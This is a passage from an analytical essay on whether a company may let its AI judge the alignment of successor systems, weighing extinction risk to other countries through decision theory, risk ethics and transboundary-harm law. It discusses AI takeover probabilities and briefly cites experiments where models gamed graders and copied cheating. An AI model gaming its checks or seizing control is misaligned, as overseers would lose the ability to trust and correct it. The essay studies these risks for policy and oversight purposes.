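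Bostrom usually recommends short delays, from nothing to a few years. They get longer if people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives. In many of his scenarios it is best to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to study. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". State A's company would go against this advice, because it plans to save time by skipping its own checks at roughly the stage when Bostrom would take more time. But he warns that a badly run pause could push the work towards less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states.

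Waiting also harms some people more than others, and it may harm State B more than State A. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so by Bostrom's reasoning they should prefer an earlier launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their higher death rates slightly outweigh this. An official in a poor country therefore can't assume that its citizens need a delay.

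That argument works only if the new medicine reaches them. Bostrom notes that citizens of a leading country might benefit more than others, but he leaves this outside the scope of his paper. For State B, it matters more than anything else in the calculation. If State A's hospitals got the treatments decades before State B's, State B's patients would have run the same risk as State A's, but many would die waiting.

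Some outsiders could be worse off even if the AI is perfectly aligned. It might do their jobs more cheaply, or give State A such a military and economic lead that State B has little say over its own affairs. If outsiders lost overall, State A's share of the net gain would be more than 100%. At 120%, State A's limit in the worked example would rise to about 2.9%, and people elsewhere would be right to oppose the project even if p were zero. In a study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave an average 18% chance that AI would concentrate power and wealth with catastrophic results by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. Tan also assumes that whoever comes second loses its sovereignty, but no one has measured how likely that is.

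In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's whole approach. He predicts that the average person would think it mad to accept a 1% chance that AI kills everyone by 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He also objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and the consent of the people at risk. The point about future generations is strong, because counting them could make L enormously larger. Bostrom acknowledges the omission, and in his forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Häggström's prediction is plausible but only a guess. Bostrom does allow for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, at a level typical of health economics research, and this lengthens his delays only somewhat. Nobody knows whether people would be more reluctant than that if the gamble included their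 children and everyone they know.

### How much risk a person would accept

Even if b equals h, two countries could disagree because their people differ in how much risk they will accept. In his 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says his own might be as high as 2%. Someone who is less curious or has more grandchildren might choose a much lower number.

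Aaronson's 2% is a Faust parameter, a limit to compare with p, but some readers took it for his estimate of how likely AI is to destroy humanity. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he did estimate a different probability, also at about 2%, that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. If State A's spokesman mentions a figure of 2%, State B's officials should ask whether that is the risk or the amount of risk State A is prepared to take.

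A risk limit that looks tiny can still allow many expected deaths. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers a lot for a single product. He doesn't think this settles the matter, because multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss can lead to strange conclusions. Blaise Pascal used the same kind of reasoning to argue that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God, and philosophers still disagree about when it is sound. This worry is weaker for the risks in the worked example, because a 0.5% chance is 5,000 times as large as one in a million, and people routinely plan for dangers with that probability.

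Häggström also warns against applying a Faust parameter separately to each new model. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one release, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for rival companies' releases too. After a few dozen releases, humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive, because the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes 50% at the 35th.

State A's company would defer to its AI repeatedly if it asked its current model to approve each successor. A 0.5% risk each time would add up to about 16% over 35 successors. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which may be wrong. If Redwood Research is right that a good enough first judge would choose a better second one, most of the danger lies in the first handover, and the total would be lower. State B should still ask for a limit on the total risk across the series, since State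 A could keep the risk of each decision under 1% and run a very large risk overall.

### Several developers deciding separately

In the calculation so far, State A goes too far because it gains too much. It could also go too far by mistake, which becomes more likely when several developers each decide alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can launch a project, and each estimates its value with some random error. A harmful project goes ahead if even one member wrongly thinks it is beneficial.

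If each of N actors has a chance e of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − e)^N. With five developers, each 20% likely to misjudge, the chance that the world gets the harmful project is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Making b equal to h wouldn't lower that chance, because nobody in this example is selfish.

The calculation assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently, but real developers read the same papers, hire from one another and may consult AI judges with similar training. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance would be 20%, so the figure for five such developers is probably between 20% and 67%. Developers are also not purely altruistic, which would raise the chance.

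Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone. The members of the group could share and discuss their evidence. If they can't, each can assume that its own estimate is the most optimistic, since its decision matters only in that case, and require a larger expected benefit before acting. State A's company could do this without an agreement with State C. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the general advice and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support it. People who went ahead without everyone's approval have sometimes done a lot of good. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the principle to ordinary inventions, but a weaker one where a mistake would be permanent.

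The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any of 190 governments could block a beneficial project, and each had an independent 2% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the project would fail about 98% of the time.

### Why nobody can put a number on p

All these limits are useful only when compared with the actual chance of failure. Saeri and colleagues provide some of the most detailed estimates. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 if organisations and governments took no extra precautions, and a 12% chance if they took practical and cost-effective ones. For misalignment, the averages were about 17% and 9%.

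Other experts have been at least as worried. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Häggström puts the current risk in double digits. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in his post *My views on "doom"* (2023). In November 2026 he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of a takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* (2026). The later warning sounds more urgent, but it can't be used in the calculation because "high" isn't a numerical probability.

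These estimates concern different events. The worked example assumes that everyone dies. For the Delphi experts, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Forecasters in tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, put the probability at between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The highest Delphi figure is about 2,000 times the lowest tournament figure, and much of the difference comes from the definition.

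None of the estimates is about deference, either. They cover AI as a whole, including the danger that would remain without it.

These figures are also opinions, with no record of past catastrophes to check them against. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarize what experts believe and are not measured frequencies. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, jokes that he got his 2% by taking the geometric mean of 50%, which his most worried friends would consider sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends would. More precise-looking numbers may have no better basis. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that the technology is changing too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form, and they list how much risk to accept as an unsolved problem.

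State B can still use the estimates to work out what kind of disagreement it has with State A. With the values in the worked example, a p of 9% is far above State A's own limit of 1%. State A would be endangering its own people for too little benefit, and State B could appeal to State A's self-interest. If p is 0.01%, deference is good for everyone, including people in State B. The unequal split leads State A to take a risk that the world should refuse only if p is between 0.1% and 1%.

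State A's company will use its own estimate of p, and an error in that estimate could matter more than the company's share of the gain. Suppose the true risk is 5% and the company puts it at 0.05%. The company would go ahead even if it valued lives in State B as highly as those in State A, so State B has good reason to ask how the company arrived at its figure.

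## Is the risk wrong because nobody abroad agreed to it?

Häggström begins his paper on the ethics of AI risk with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives, and the bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks the passenger whether to try jumping the gap. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

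He then compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had to decide in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5. The driver knew the odds, was risking four lives and had asked permission. Altman had no reliable estimate of the odds, and eight billion lives were at stake if the model turned out to be both able and inclined to seize control of the world. As far as Häggström could tell, Altman had asked very few of the people at risk, or none. No catastrophe followed the release, but a driver who jumped the bridge without asking would also get across 99 times out of 100, and his passengers would still have reason to be furious.

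State B's officials could likewise object that the lives at risk are their citizens' and that State A had no right to gamble with them. They wouldn't have to show that State A takes too large a share of the gain or that its company has miscalculated the danger.

The taxi case is easier than the real one because five minutes hardly matter to anyone in the car. Suppose one of the relatives is having a heart attack and the hospital is on the other side of the bridge. If the other passengers refuse to jump, they protect themselves, but she may die. Some people in State B are in her position because they have diseases that a more cautiously built AI might cure too late for them. Others are young and healthy and would rather wait. Whatever State A does, some people in State B will bear a risk they didn't agree to.

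### A veto for everyone

Under informed consent in medicine, a doctor explains a treatment and its risks, and the patient may refuse it. This works partly because one patient's refusal doesn't stop others from accepting. Häggström, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, doubts that informed consent can work for large engineering projects. If everyone affected by a project may refuse it, somebody will, so the rule would in effect ban any project that affects many people. If they may not refuse, Hansson thinks the arrangement shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

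If all eight billion people at risk had a veto over State A's plan and only one in a hundred million objected, 80 people could each stop it. If waiting also endangers people, some of those who would die waiting could claim a veto over the delay.

The closest case Häggström finds is geoengineering, which would also affect virtually everyone. It means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, for example by putting sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong (2016) examines a proposal that geoengineering researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects and, ideally, obtain their informed consent beforehand. He finds it practically impossible to ask them all, and future generations can't answer. Nobody can properly inform people about effects that scientists don't yet understand, and agreement is hardly voluntary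 if people can't opt out.

All of these difficulties apply to State A's plan, and deferring to the AI makes it even harder to inform people. The company's own staff can't follow the analysis behind the AI's verdict, so they couldn't explain to anyone in State B exactly what the company was asking them to accept.

Wong doesn't conclude that geoengineering must be illegitimate. He argues that people who insist on everyone's explicit consent usually have participatory democracy in mind, in which those subject to a decision help make it. Someone who prefers representative democracy may be satisfied if legitimate representatives decide. Wong leaves the choice between these ideals open, and he thinks agreement on one is especially unlikely between countries.

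### When one may expose others to a risk

Since State A can't get everyone's consent, it needs some other justification for endangering people in State B. Robert Nozick looked for one in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a book that starts from individual rights. State A clearly may not kill someone in State B, but it is less clear whether slightly raising her chance of dying violates her rights. If any increase counts, nobody may drive a car in a town where other people live. Counting only large increases avoids this problem but requires a limit. According to Hansson's entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick had doubts about any such limit. In the rights tradition, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so it is hard to see why imposing a small risk of death would not violate the rights of the person endangered.

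Nozick also considers a system in which people may do what they like to others as long as they compensate them afterwards. His objections to it fit State A's case rather well. Some injuries may be beyond compensation, as extinction surely is. The person who causes the injury may not be able to pay. And people fear some acts even when they know they will get full compensation. He imagines a man who learns that someone may break his arm in the next month and will pay him $2,000 if that happens. The man spends the month apprehensive, and if nobody breaks his arm, he gets nothing for his fear. People in State B could live with that kind of fear for years, and if the AI turned out to be aligned, nobody would owe them anything for it.

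Fear alone gives State B a weak objection, though, because it may be out of proportion to the danger. Nozick wonders whether people who grew up with such risks would tolerate them. He also holds that those who forbid an activity because it might harm them must compensate the people the ban disadvantages, so State A might demand compensation from State B for the delay. But having to keep checking its own products probably doesn't disadvantage a company in the relevant way.

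Hansson's own proposal, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from a right not to be exposed to any risk by others. Others may override this right if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, motorists endanger one another, but each is better off than if none of them could drive. People can also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits.

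State B has no AI developer, so it can't expose State A to the same kind of risk in return. It may well impose other risks, such as a virus escaping from one of its laboratories, and it may get cheap software and new medicines from AI. Whether this is enough depends on the size of the risks and benefits. In the worked example, the exposure works slightly to outsiders' advantage on average if the risk is 0.05%. But they receive 60% of the gain and would suffer 96% of the deaths, which is hard to call equitable. There also isn't much of a system, because State A's company sets its own limit on the risk, whereas traffic laws bind every driver.

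This is probably State B's best argument, since it explains why driving is acceptable without everyone's consent but the kind of deference State A plans is not. Its weakness is the word "equitable", which the two states will interpret differently.

Expected-value reasoning, which the worked example relied on, recommends the option with the best expected total, whether or not anyone agreed to it. Hansson gives two cases in which this seems wrong. In the first, it recommends a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die over a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, because the expected number of deaths is half as large, although a cautious person might want above all to avoid the larger disaster. In the second, it recommends exposing one person to a 90% chance of death over exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. Someone who thinks the one person has a special complaint can't accept that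 the expected total decides the question, and may object in the same way when the total favours State A.

The result also depends on whose values the calculation uses. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemical guest commentary, argues that many people at AI companies lean towards maximising the total wellbeing of all sentient beings, including any sentient AIs. Such a person might accept some risk of human extinction for a chance of creating vast numbers of happy AIs. The commentary cites the researcher Andrew Critch's guess that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. It also concedes that the people it names may not want humans to die out. State B can still reasonably ask what the company counted as a benefit.

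William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, wants a much stricter version of the calculation. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he opposes any action that imposes significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits of 1.1 times the harms would not be enough, because the estimates could easily be wrong by more than that, but benefits of ten times the harms might be. In the worked example, a tenfold margin would lower the world's limit from 0.1% to about 0.01%. Saunders also wants independent parties to review the case, and he ranks the kinds of evidence developers might offer. Solid theory and a safety case that scientists broadly accept come near the top. An argument that has never faced independent scrutiny comes second from the bottom, just above "vibes". An AI's verdict that the company's staff can't check and nobody outside the company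 has seen would rank about as low as that argument.

### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualists object to adding up gains and losses across people. On the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view, an act is right only if one can justify it to each person individually. In an example from *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018), the contractualist saves a woman's life rather than sparing other people a mild headache, however many people would have one.

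It is less obvious whether State A would have to justify to someone in State B the small risk she runs now or her death if the worst happens. Johann Frick argued in 2015 that contractualists should consider each person's prospects before the decision. In an example of his that Rüger retells, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand children will die. Someone who judges by the outcome rejects the risky vaccine, because the children who die have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg.

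Frick chooses it. If full health counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, each child's prospects are worth 9.99 with the risky vaccine and 8 with the safe one. Whatever happens afterwards, the doctors can tell every family that they did what was best for that family's child. (*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* objects that this way of thinking can't explain why anyone should then compensate the victims.)

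State A can say the same only if deference improves the prospects of each person in State B. With a 0.5% risk and the values in the worked example, it probably doesn't improve those of a healthy 20-year-old. It may improve those of a patient with a 10% chance of dying in the next year, if deference brings a cure a year sooner and the cure reaches her. Frick's method compares the strongest individual complaints on each side, and her complaint against waiting is much stronger than the 20-year-old's against going ahead. A theory designed to protect individuals could therefore favour State A. State B should press State A on whether the cure would reach her.

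Judging by the outcome also protects State B less than one might expect. With the risky vaccine, some children will almost certainly die, because each child's risk is independent of the others'. Deference at a risk of 0.5% has a 99.5% chance of killing nobody and a 0.5% chance of killing everybody. A contractualist could say that the complaint in the second case would be overwhelming, but would then have to decide whether to discount it for being unlikely. Discounting it leads back towards Frick's view. Refusing to discount it would forbid almost everything, a problem Fried (2012) raises in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* for extending such principles to everyday risks.

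Rüger raises a different problem for Frick. A villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes and forces someone else to choose his targets. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, he will kill the person inside. If he shoots at the other 25, their heavy glass will stop the bullets but splinter and disfigure the people inside. When the chooser can see who is in the weak box, a contractualist protects that person. When the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box, and Frick's method favours shooting at that box. Rüger can't see why opaque boxes should make a difference.

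State A's company could benefit from the same kind of ignorance. As long as it doesn't study which countries a failure would hit hardest, everyone's risk looks small and equal. If it studied this, it might find that countries that run their hospitals and power grids on its models face far more risk than others. Frick excuses ignorance when finding out would be too great a burden. State B could ask how great a burden the study would be, and offer to help.

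### What might stand in for consent

More than a billion people use AI products, many of them in countries like State B, and State A could take this as a kind of agreement. Wong uses the term "implied consent" for agreement inferred from what people do in a sufficiently similar situation. He objects that this inference requires an objective way to compare the risks, and that people may follow different values in a market than they do elsewhere. It also lets experts decide what other people have agreed to.

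Buying an AI product is particularly weak evidence of consent to this risk. Someone who pays for help with her tax return has agreed to the product's terms, but not to the company no longer checking whether its next system is safe, and she probably doesn't know that it plans to stop. Cancelling her subscription wouldn't reduce the danger to her. Most of the world's people aren't customers at all. Their neighbours' purchases may be evidence that AI is useful, which matters for the size of the gain, but they can't count as permission from people who bought nothing.

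Consent by governments is more promising. State B's government could agree to the plan on conditions, as governments agree to many things on their citizens' behalf, which would avoid having to ask everyone. In the debate on geoengineering, Wong reports a proposal that a decision is legitimate if the political institutions making it are legitimate, represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. A dictator's consent would not meet that standard, nor would a minister's if it was given because State A had threatened to cut off access to its models. Even a good government might lack the authority to accept a large risk of its whole population's death, since consent can't normally justify some things, such as slavery. A government's silence also doesn't count as consent if it has never heard of the plan.

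State A might argue instead that people abroad would agree if it asked them. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker believes that everyone now alive would take some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström expects most people to refuse such a gamble. Neither has shown he is right. Decker's claim is also too vague to help State A, because "some risk" could mean one in a million. And deferring to an AI would mostly just bring the benefits sooner.

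Philosophers have tried to make hypothetical consent more precise by imagining people who choose the rules of a society without knowing who in it they will be. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the rules with the highest expected value, weighting each position by the chance of ending up in it. A person with a 4% chance of living in State A and a 96% chance of living elsewhere would then set the limit at 0.1%, the world's limit in the worked example. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, and someone that cautious might refuse any avoidable risk of extinction. Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that such thought experiments help with real risks. Wong adds that if the imagined agreement matters morally because it is made under fair conditions, one could appeal to fairness directly and leave consent out.

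A simpler objection is that State A could ask the people in State B what they want. A surgeon may rely on what an unconscious patient would have wanted because the patient can't answer.

An opinion survey is the cheapest way to ask people abroad whether they accept the risk. Häggström refers to polls suggesting that, at least in the West, a silent majority wants to slow the race to superintelligence. The two press reports he cites, from 2023 and 2025, concern the United States and Britain. They are little evidence of opinion in poorer countries, where people might have more to gain from cheap medicine or more to lose from a concentration of power.

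Surveys are also better at refuting a claim of consent than at establishing one. If State A asserts that people abroad would welcome its plan and most of them tell a pollster they oppose it, that counts against the claim. If most of them approve, State A still has only an answer to one question, from people who may have barely thought about it and had no chance to change the plan or attach conditions. A question about "advanced AI" also wouldn't cover deference. A useful survey would describe the plan, explain what could go wrong and what would be lost by waiting, and put the same questions to people in many countries. State B's government could use the answers to help decide whether to agree, but the decision would still be its own.

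### The risks of ordinary life

State A may reply to State B that nobody gets to approve every risk that others impose on them. Decker points out that people endanger strangers whenever they drive to work or talk to someone while carrying the flu, and that a sick person could start an epidemic that kills everyone. Häggström similarly concedes that crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War, and that nobody should ask the world's permission to do it.

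Exposing someone to a risk without her consent is sometimes permissible and sometimes not, as McCarthy says in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*. The size of the risk matters. *Risk Ethics* contrasts a driver who has a 1 in 10 chance of hitting a pedestrian with one whose chance is 1 in a billion, and most people would condemn only the first. Road crashes kill somewhat more than a million people a year, or about 1 in 7,000 of the world's population. A single decision to defer at a risk of 0.5% would expose each person to about 35 times the danger from a year of everybody's driving.

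A person can believe in a right against serious risks and use numbers to tell which risks are serious, without adding up benefits to other people. Arguing about numbers therefore doesn't commit anyone to the view that only consequences matter, though Decker thinks it does. Nozick's problem remains, since nobody has a principled way to set the limit. But 0.5% seems to be above any limit that still keeps people safe on the roads. At 0.01%, which is close to a year's risk from traffic, State B has to rely on differences other than the size of the risk.

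A society can correct its mistakes about ordinary risks. Around 1990, before carmakers introduced airbags on a large scale, safety engineers tested them with dummies of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women. The airbags still caused many injuries, mostly minor, and the engineers used data from real accidents to make them safer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as an example of why new products need to be monitored after their release. After a catastrophe that killed everyone or put an AI permanently in control, nobody could make the next version safer.

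Irreversibility alone doesn't decide the question, because smaller failures may come first and give people time to learn, as OpenAI did from the break-in at Hugging Face. Waiting is also irreversible for people who die in the meantime. But not waiting would save them only if the AI arrived in time to help, and a failed handover could also kill people who would otherwise have lived for decades.

State B's people also can't escape the risk. Someone who is afraid of flying can take the train, but no one can move to a country that a hostile superintelligence couldn't reach. Many ordinary risks are nearly as hard to escape, since a pedestrian can't avoid roads altogether, but she can vote for a government that lowers the speed limit. She doesn't need to consent to each passing car because she has a say in the rules that every driver must follow. State B's citizens have no comparable say in the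 rules that bind State A's company.

### Permission without a veto

Häggström accepts that informed consent is the wrong model for decisions of this size, but he thinks AI companies would still need "democratically legitimate collective consent" before going ahead. He says such consent would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw none of this.

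A collective decision can bind people who voted against it, so it avoids Hansson's problem with vetoes. It also allows for the passenger with the heart attack, whose interests others have to weigh against their own. But an election in State A, however well run, would give authority only over people who could vote in it. If 90% of State A's voters approved the plan, more people would have decided to endanger State B's citizens, who would still have had no part in the decision.

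Saunders tells developers to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow. For risks to the whole world, they should ideally include people outside the United States and try to learn what the public thinks. At a minimum, someone without a conflict of interest should take part. He accepts that consulting more people can take too long or reveal secrets, but he wants developers to identify a specific threat before they cite secrecy as a reason not to consult others. Developers can also ask people about hypothetical situations well in advance.

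State A's company has time to consult State B, because it plans to defer to its AI next year. If a reckless rival were a month from overtaking it, the company might reasonably say that it couldn't consult State B first, just as a surgeon can't wait for an unconscious patient to wake up. That excuse is much weaker if the company saw the emergency coming and consulted nobody.

State B can still object that it wasn't asked, even if the plan turns out to be good for it. A doctor who slips a patient a helpful drug without asking has still wronged him, although less seriously than if the drug had been harmful. If the risk from deference were 0.01% and the benefits reached everyone, State B's complaint would be similarly mild and might not justify a long delay. At 0.5%, State A would be imposing a grave and possibly permanent danger on people who stood to lose more than they gained. State B's officials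 could then ask which body approved the plan and who represented State B in it.

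## What the law on cross-border pollution would require

State B's officials might have more success with a legal rule than with a moral principle, which State A can simply reject. No treaty deals with companies that let an AI judge alignment, so the officials would have to argue from the law on what a state owes its neighbours when a company on its territory harms or endangers them. Governments and courts have been developing that law since the 1920s, and much of it goes back to a dispute about smoke.

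### The smelter at Trail

In the 1920s a Canadian company ran one of the continent's largest smelters at Trail, British Columbia, in a gorge on the Columbia River about seven miles from the United States. By 1930 the smelter was releasing 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day as sulphur dioxide, which drifted down the valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926, according to the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), which reprints the decisions that settled the dispute.

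The company investigated, accepted that it had done damage and paid some of the farmers. The settlements stopped after local people formed an association in 1928 and agreed not to settle without its board's consent. By then the American government had complained to Canada's. A joint commission of the two countries estimated the damage done before 1932 at $350,000. In a 1935 treaty, Canada agreed to pay that sum and to let three arbitrators (an American, a Canadian and a Belgian) decide what to do about any later damage.

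In 1938 the arbitrators awarded another $78,000 for harm to farmland and forest up to October 1937. They gave nothing to local businesses whose customers had become poorer, because they found such losses too indirect and uncertain. They also gave nothing for seedlings that might have grown from trees the smoke had killed in 1931.

Their final award, in 1941, set out the rule that made the case famous. No state may use its territory, or let anyone else use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence of injury is "clear and convincing". The arbitrators knew of no earlier international case on air pollution, so they relied mainly on disputes between American states. In one, Missouri had failed to stop Illinois from polluting their shared rivers, partly because Missouri polluted them too.

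A Swiss case concerned danger rather than damage: a shooting range in the canton of Aargau endangered people in neighbouring Solothurn. The federal court closed the range, then let it reopen after improvements, although some risk remained. It held that Solothurn couldn't demand the removal of all danger, and that Aargau had to take only the precautions that a range in the middle of a canton would need. State A might like that standard, because it could treat people in State B as it treats its own citizens and say it had done enough. But its own citizens may accept a higher risk because they expect a larger share of the gain than people in State B would get.

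Before setting permanent rules for the smelter, the arbitrators had two scientists spend about three years studying how the smoke moved, using balloons, aircraft and automatic gas recorders. The rules limited hourly sulphur emissions according to the season, the time of day and the wind. In the growing season the smelter could release 11 tons of sulphur an hour in the best conditions, but none in the early morning if the air was still and the wind unfavourable. If a recorder six miles away showed too much gas, the smelter had to cut its emissions or shut down. Both governments could send inspectors into the plant. Once the governments had agreed how to handle claims, any further damage would require compensation, even if the smelter had obeyed every rule.

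State B would welcome similar rules for State A's company, with foreign inspectors and limits that tighten when the readings get worse. But the arbitrators could measure sulphur dioxide on both sides of the border, and nobody has an instrument that measures alignment. Canada had also agreed by treaty to carry out their decision, but State A has made no such agreement. An international court can't decide a case against a state that hasn't accepted its authority.

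### From fumes to a general duty of care

The rule in the award covered only fumes, but in 1972 governments at a United Nations conference in Stockholm adopted a broader one. Under Principle 21 of their declaration, states have the right to exploit their own resources and the responsibility to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states. A declaration isn't a treaty, but the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, held in 1996 that this general obligation had become part of international law.

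The Court applied the obligation in 2010 in *Pulp Mills*, a case that Argentina brought against Uruguay over two mills on the river between them. It held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment, and must assess the effects of a risky industrial project on its neighbours beforehand. Uruguay had broken a treaty between the two countries by authorising the mills before it gave the required notice. But Argentina hadn't proved unlawful pollution, and the Court let the mill that was already running stay open. State B could likewise win on procedure without stopping the project it objects to.

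The duty in these cases is one of due diligence, which means taking all reasonable measures to prevent harm. A court judges the state's conduct, so State A could regulate its company carefully and not have broken the law even if a catastrophe followed. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that the more probable and serious the harm, the more a state has to do. A state may have to take precautionary measures, keep up with the science, assess risks, and notify and consult other states. For climate change the Court called the standard "stringent", and *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) describes it as a duty to do one's utmost.

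In its climate opinion, the Court applied the duty to a danger that many countries create and all of them share. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only harm that passes directly from one country to another, as the smoke from Trail did. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, a law firm's summary, adds that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole. If they owed a similar duty for AI, State B could complain without showing that it was in more danger than anyone else. Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations* notes that such opinions don't bind states, but that the support of all fifteen judges makes this one influential.

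A company's conduct doesn't count as the state's own, but as Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* explains, a state can still be responsible for failing to regulate private companies with due diligence. State A would therefore have a weak defence if it said that the company, not the government, is deferring to an AI.

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) gives two examples. (The Commission is a group of lawyers whom the United Nations asks to write down and develop international law.) After a spill from the Sandoz chemical company polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry with due diligence. The other example dates from the American Civil War, when British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*. Britain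 later argued that it had needed to take only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected that a state whose laws are too weak to meet its international duties has to change them. State A therefore couldn't use its lack of a law on AI companies as an excuse.

### Taking the plan through the 2001 articles

Due diligence is a vague standard, and State B's officials would want to know what State A must do and when. The most detailed answer is in the nineteen articles of the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). We assume for now that State A accepts them as binding. Under the articles, State A is the "state of origin", where the risky activity takes place, and State B is a "state likely to be affected".

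Unlikely harm can qualify under Article 2, which includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" as well as a high probability of significant harm. The International Law Commission considers the chance and size of the harm together, much as an expected-value calculation does. A 0.5% chance of killing everyone would surely qualify. A 0.01% chance probably would too, since it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, though the Commission set no numerical threshold.

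Under Article 6, the company would need permission from State A's government before carrying out the plan. The company already builds AI systems, but the article also requires permission for a major change to an existing activity, and one of the Commission's examples is the large-scale use of new technology. Replacing human judges with an AI would count as such a change if it may increase the risk. So far the government has known of the plan and done nothing to stop it. Article 6 would require it to decide whether to permit the plan, and perhaps to withdraw its permission if the company broke the conditions.

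Under Article 7 the government must base this decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. Companies usually carry out these assessments themselves, and each state decides what the assessments must contain. State A's company might be tempted to have the model assess its own reliability. But the International Law Commission presumes that the state will appoint an authority to evaluate the assessment and will accept responsibility for the result. If that authority could follow the model's analysis no better than the company's staff could, State B could argue that State A had not assessed the risk at all.

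If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires State A to notify State B and send it the technical information behind the assessment, including the analysis. State A must then wait up to six months for a reply before it decides. Article 13 requires both governments to inform the people who might be harmed and find out what they think. An international survey could help with this. Six months would be a very long wait for State A if a rival were close behind, but the articles contain no exception for urgency.

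State B learned of the plan from the news, so State A may have decided that it had no duty to notify. Article 11 covers this case, and is probably the most useful of the nineteen articles for a government that nobody has consulted. It lets State B send a documented explanation of why it believes it is at risk, which must be more than "a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". Experiments in which models gamed their graders or copied one another's cheating would support that explanation. If State A still sees no duty to notify, it must give documented reasons and, if State B remains unsatisfied, enter into consultations. During the consultations, State B can ask State A to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the plan for a reasonable period.

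The two states must consult in good faith and look for a fair balance of their interests. Article 10 lists the factors they should consider, without giving any of them more weight than another. State B would argue that the harm would be large and impossible to repair, and that the company could carry on the same work by other means, by going more slowly and keeping its staff's checks. State A would stress the benefits of the project and the cost of the delay. The list also includes whether State B will help pay for prevention and how strictly it regulates similar activities itself. State B might offer to fund some of the human checking, but its case would be weaker if its own hospitals relied on AI products that nobody there had tested.

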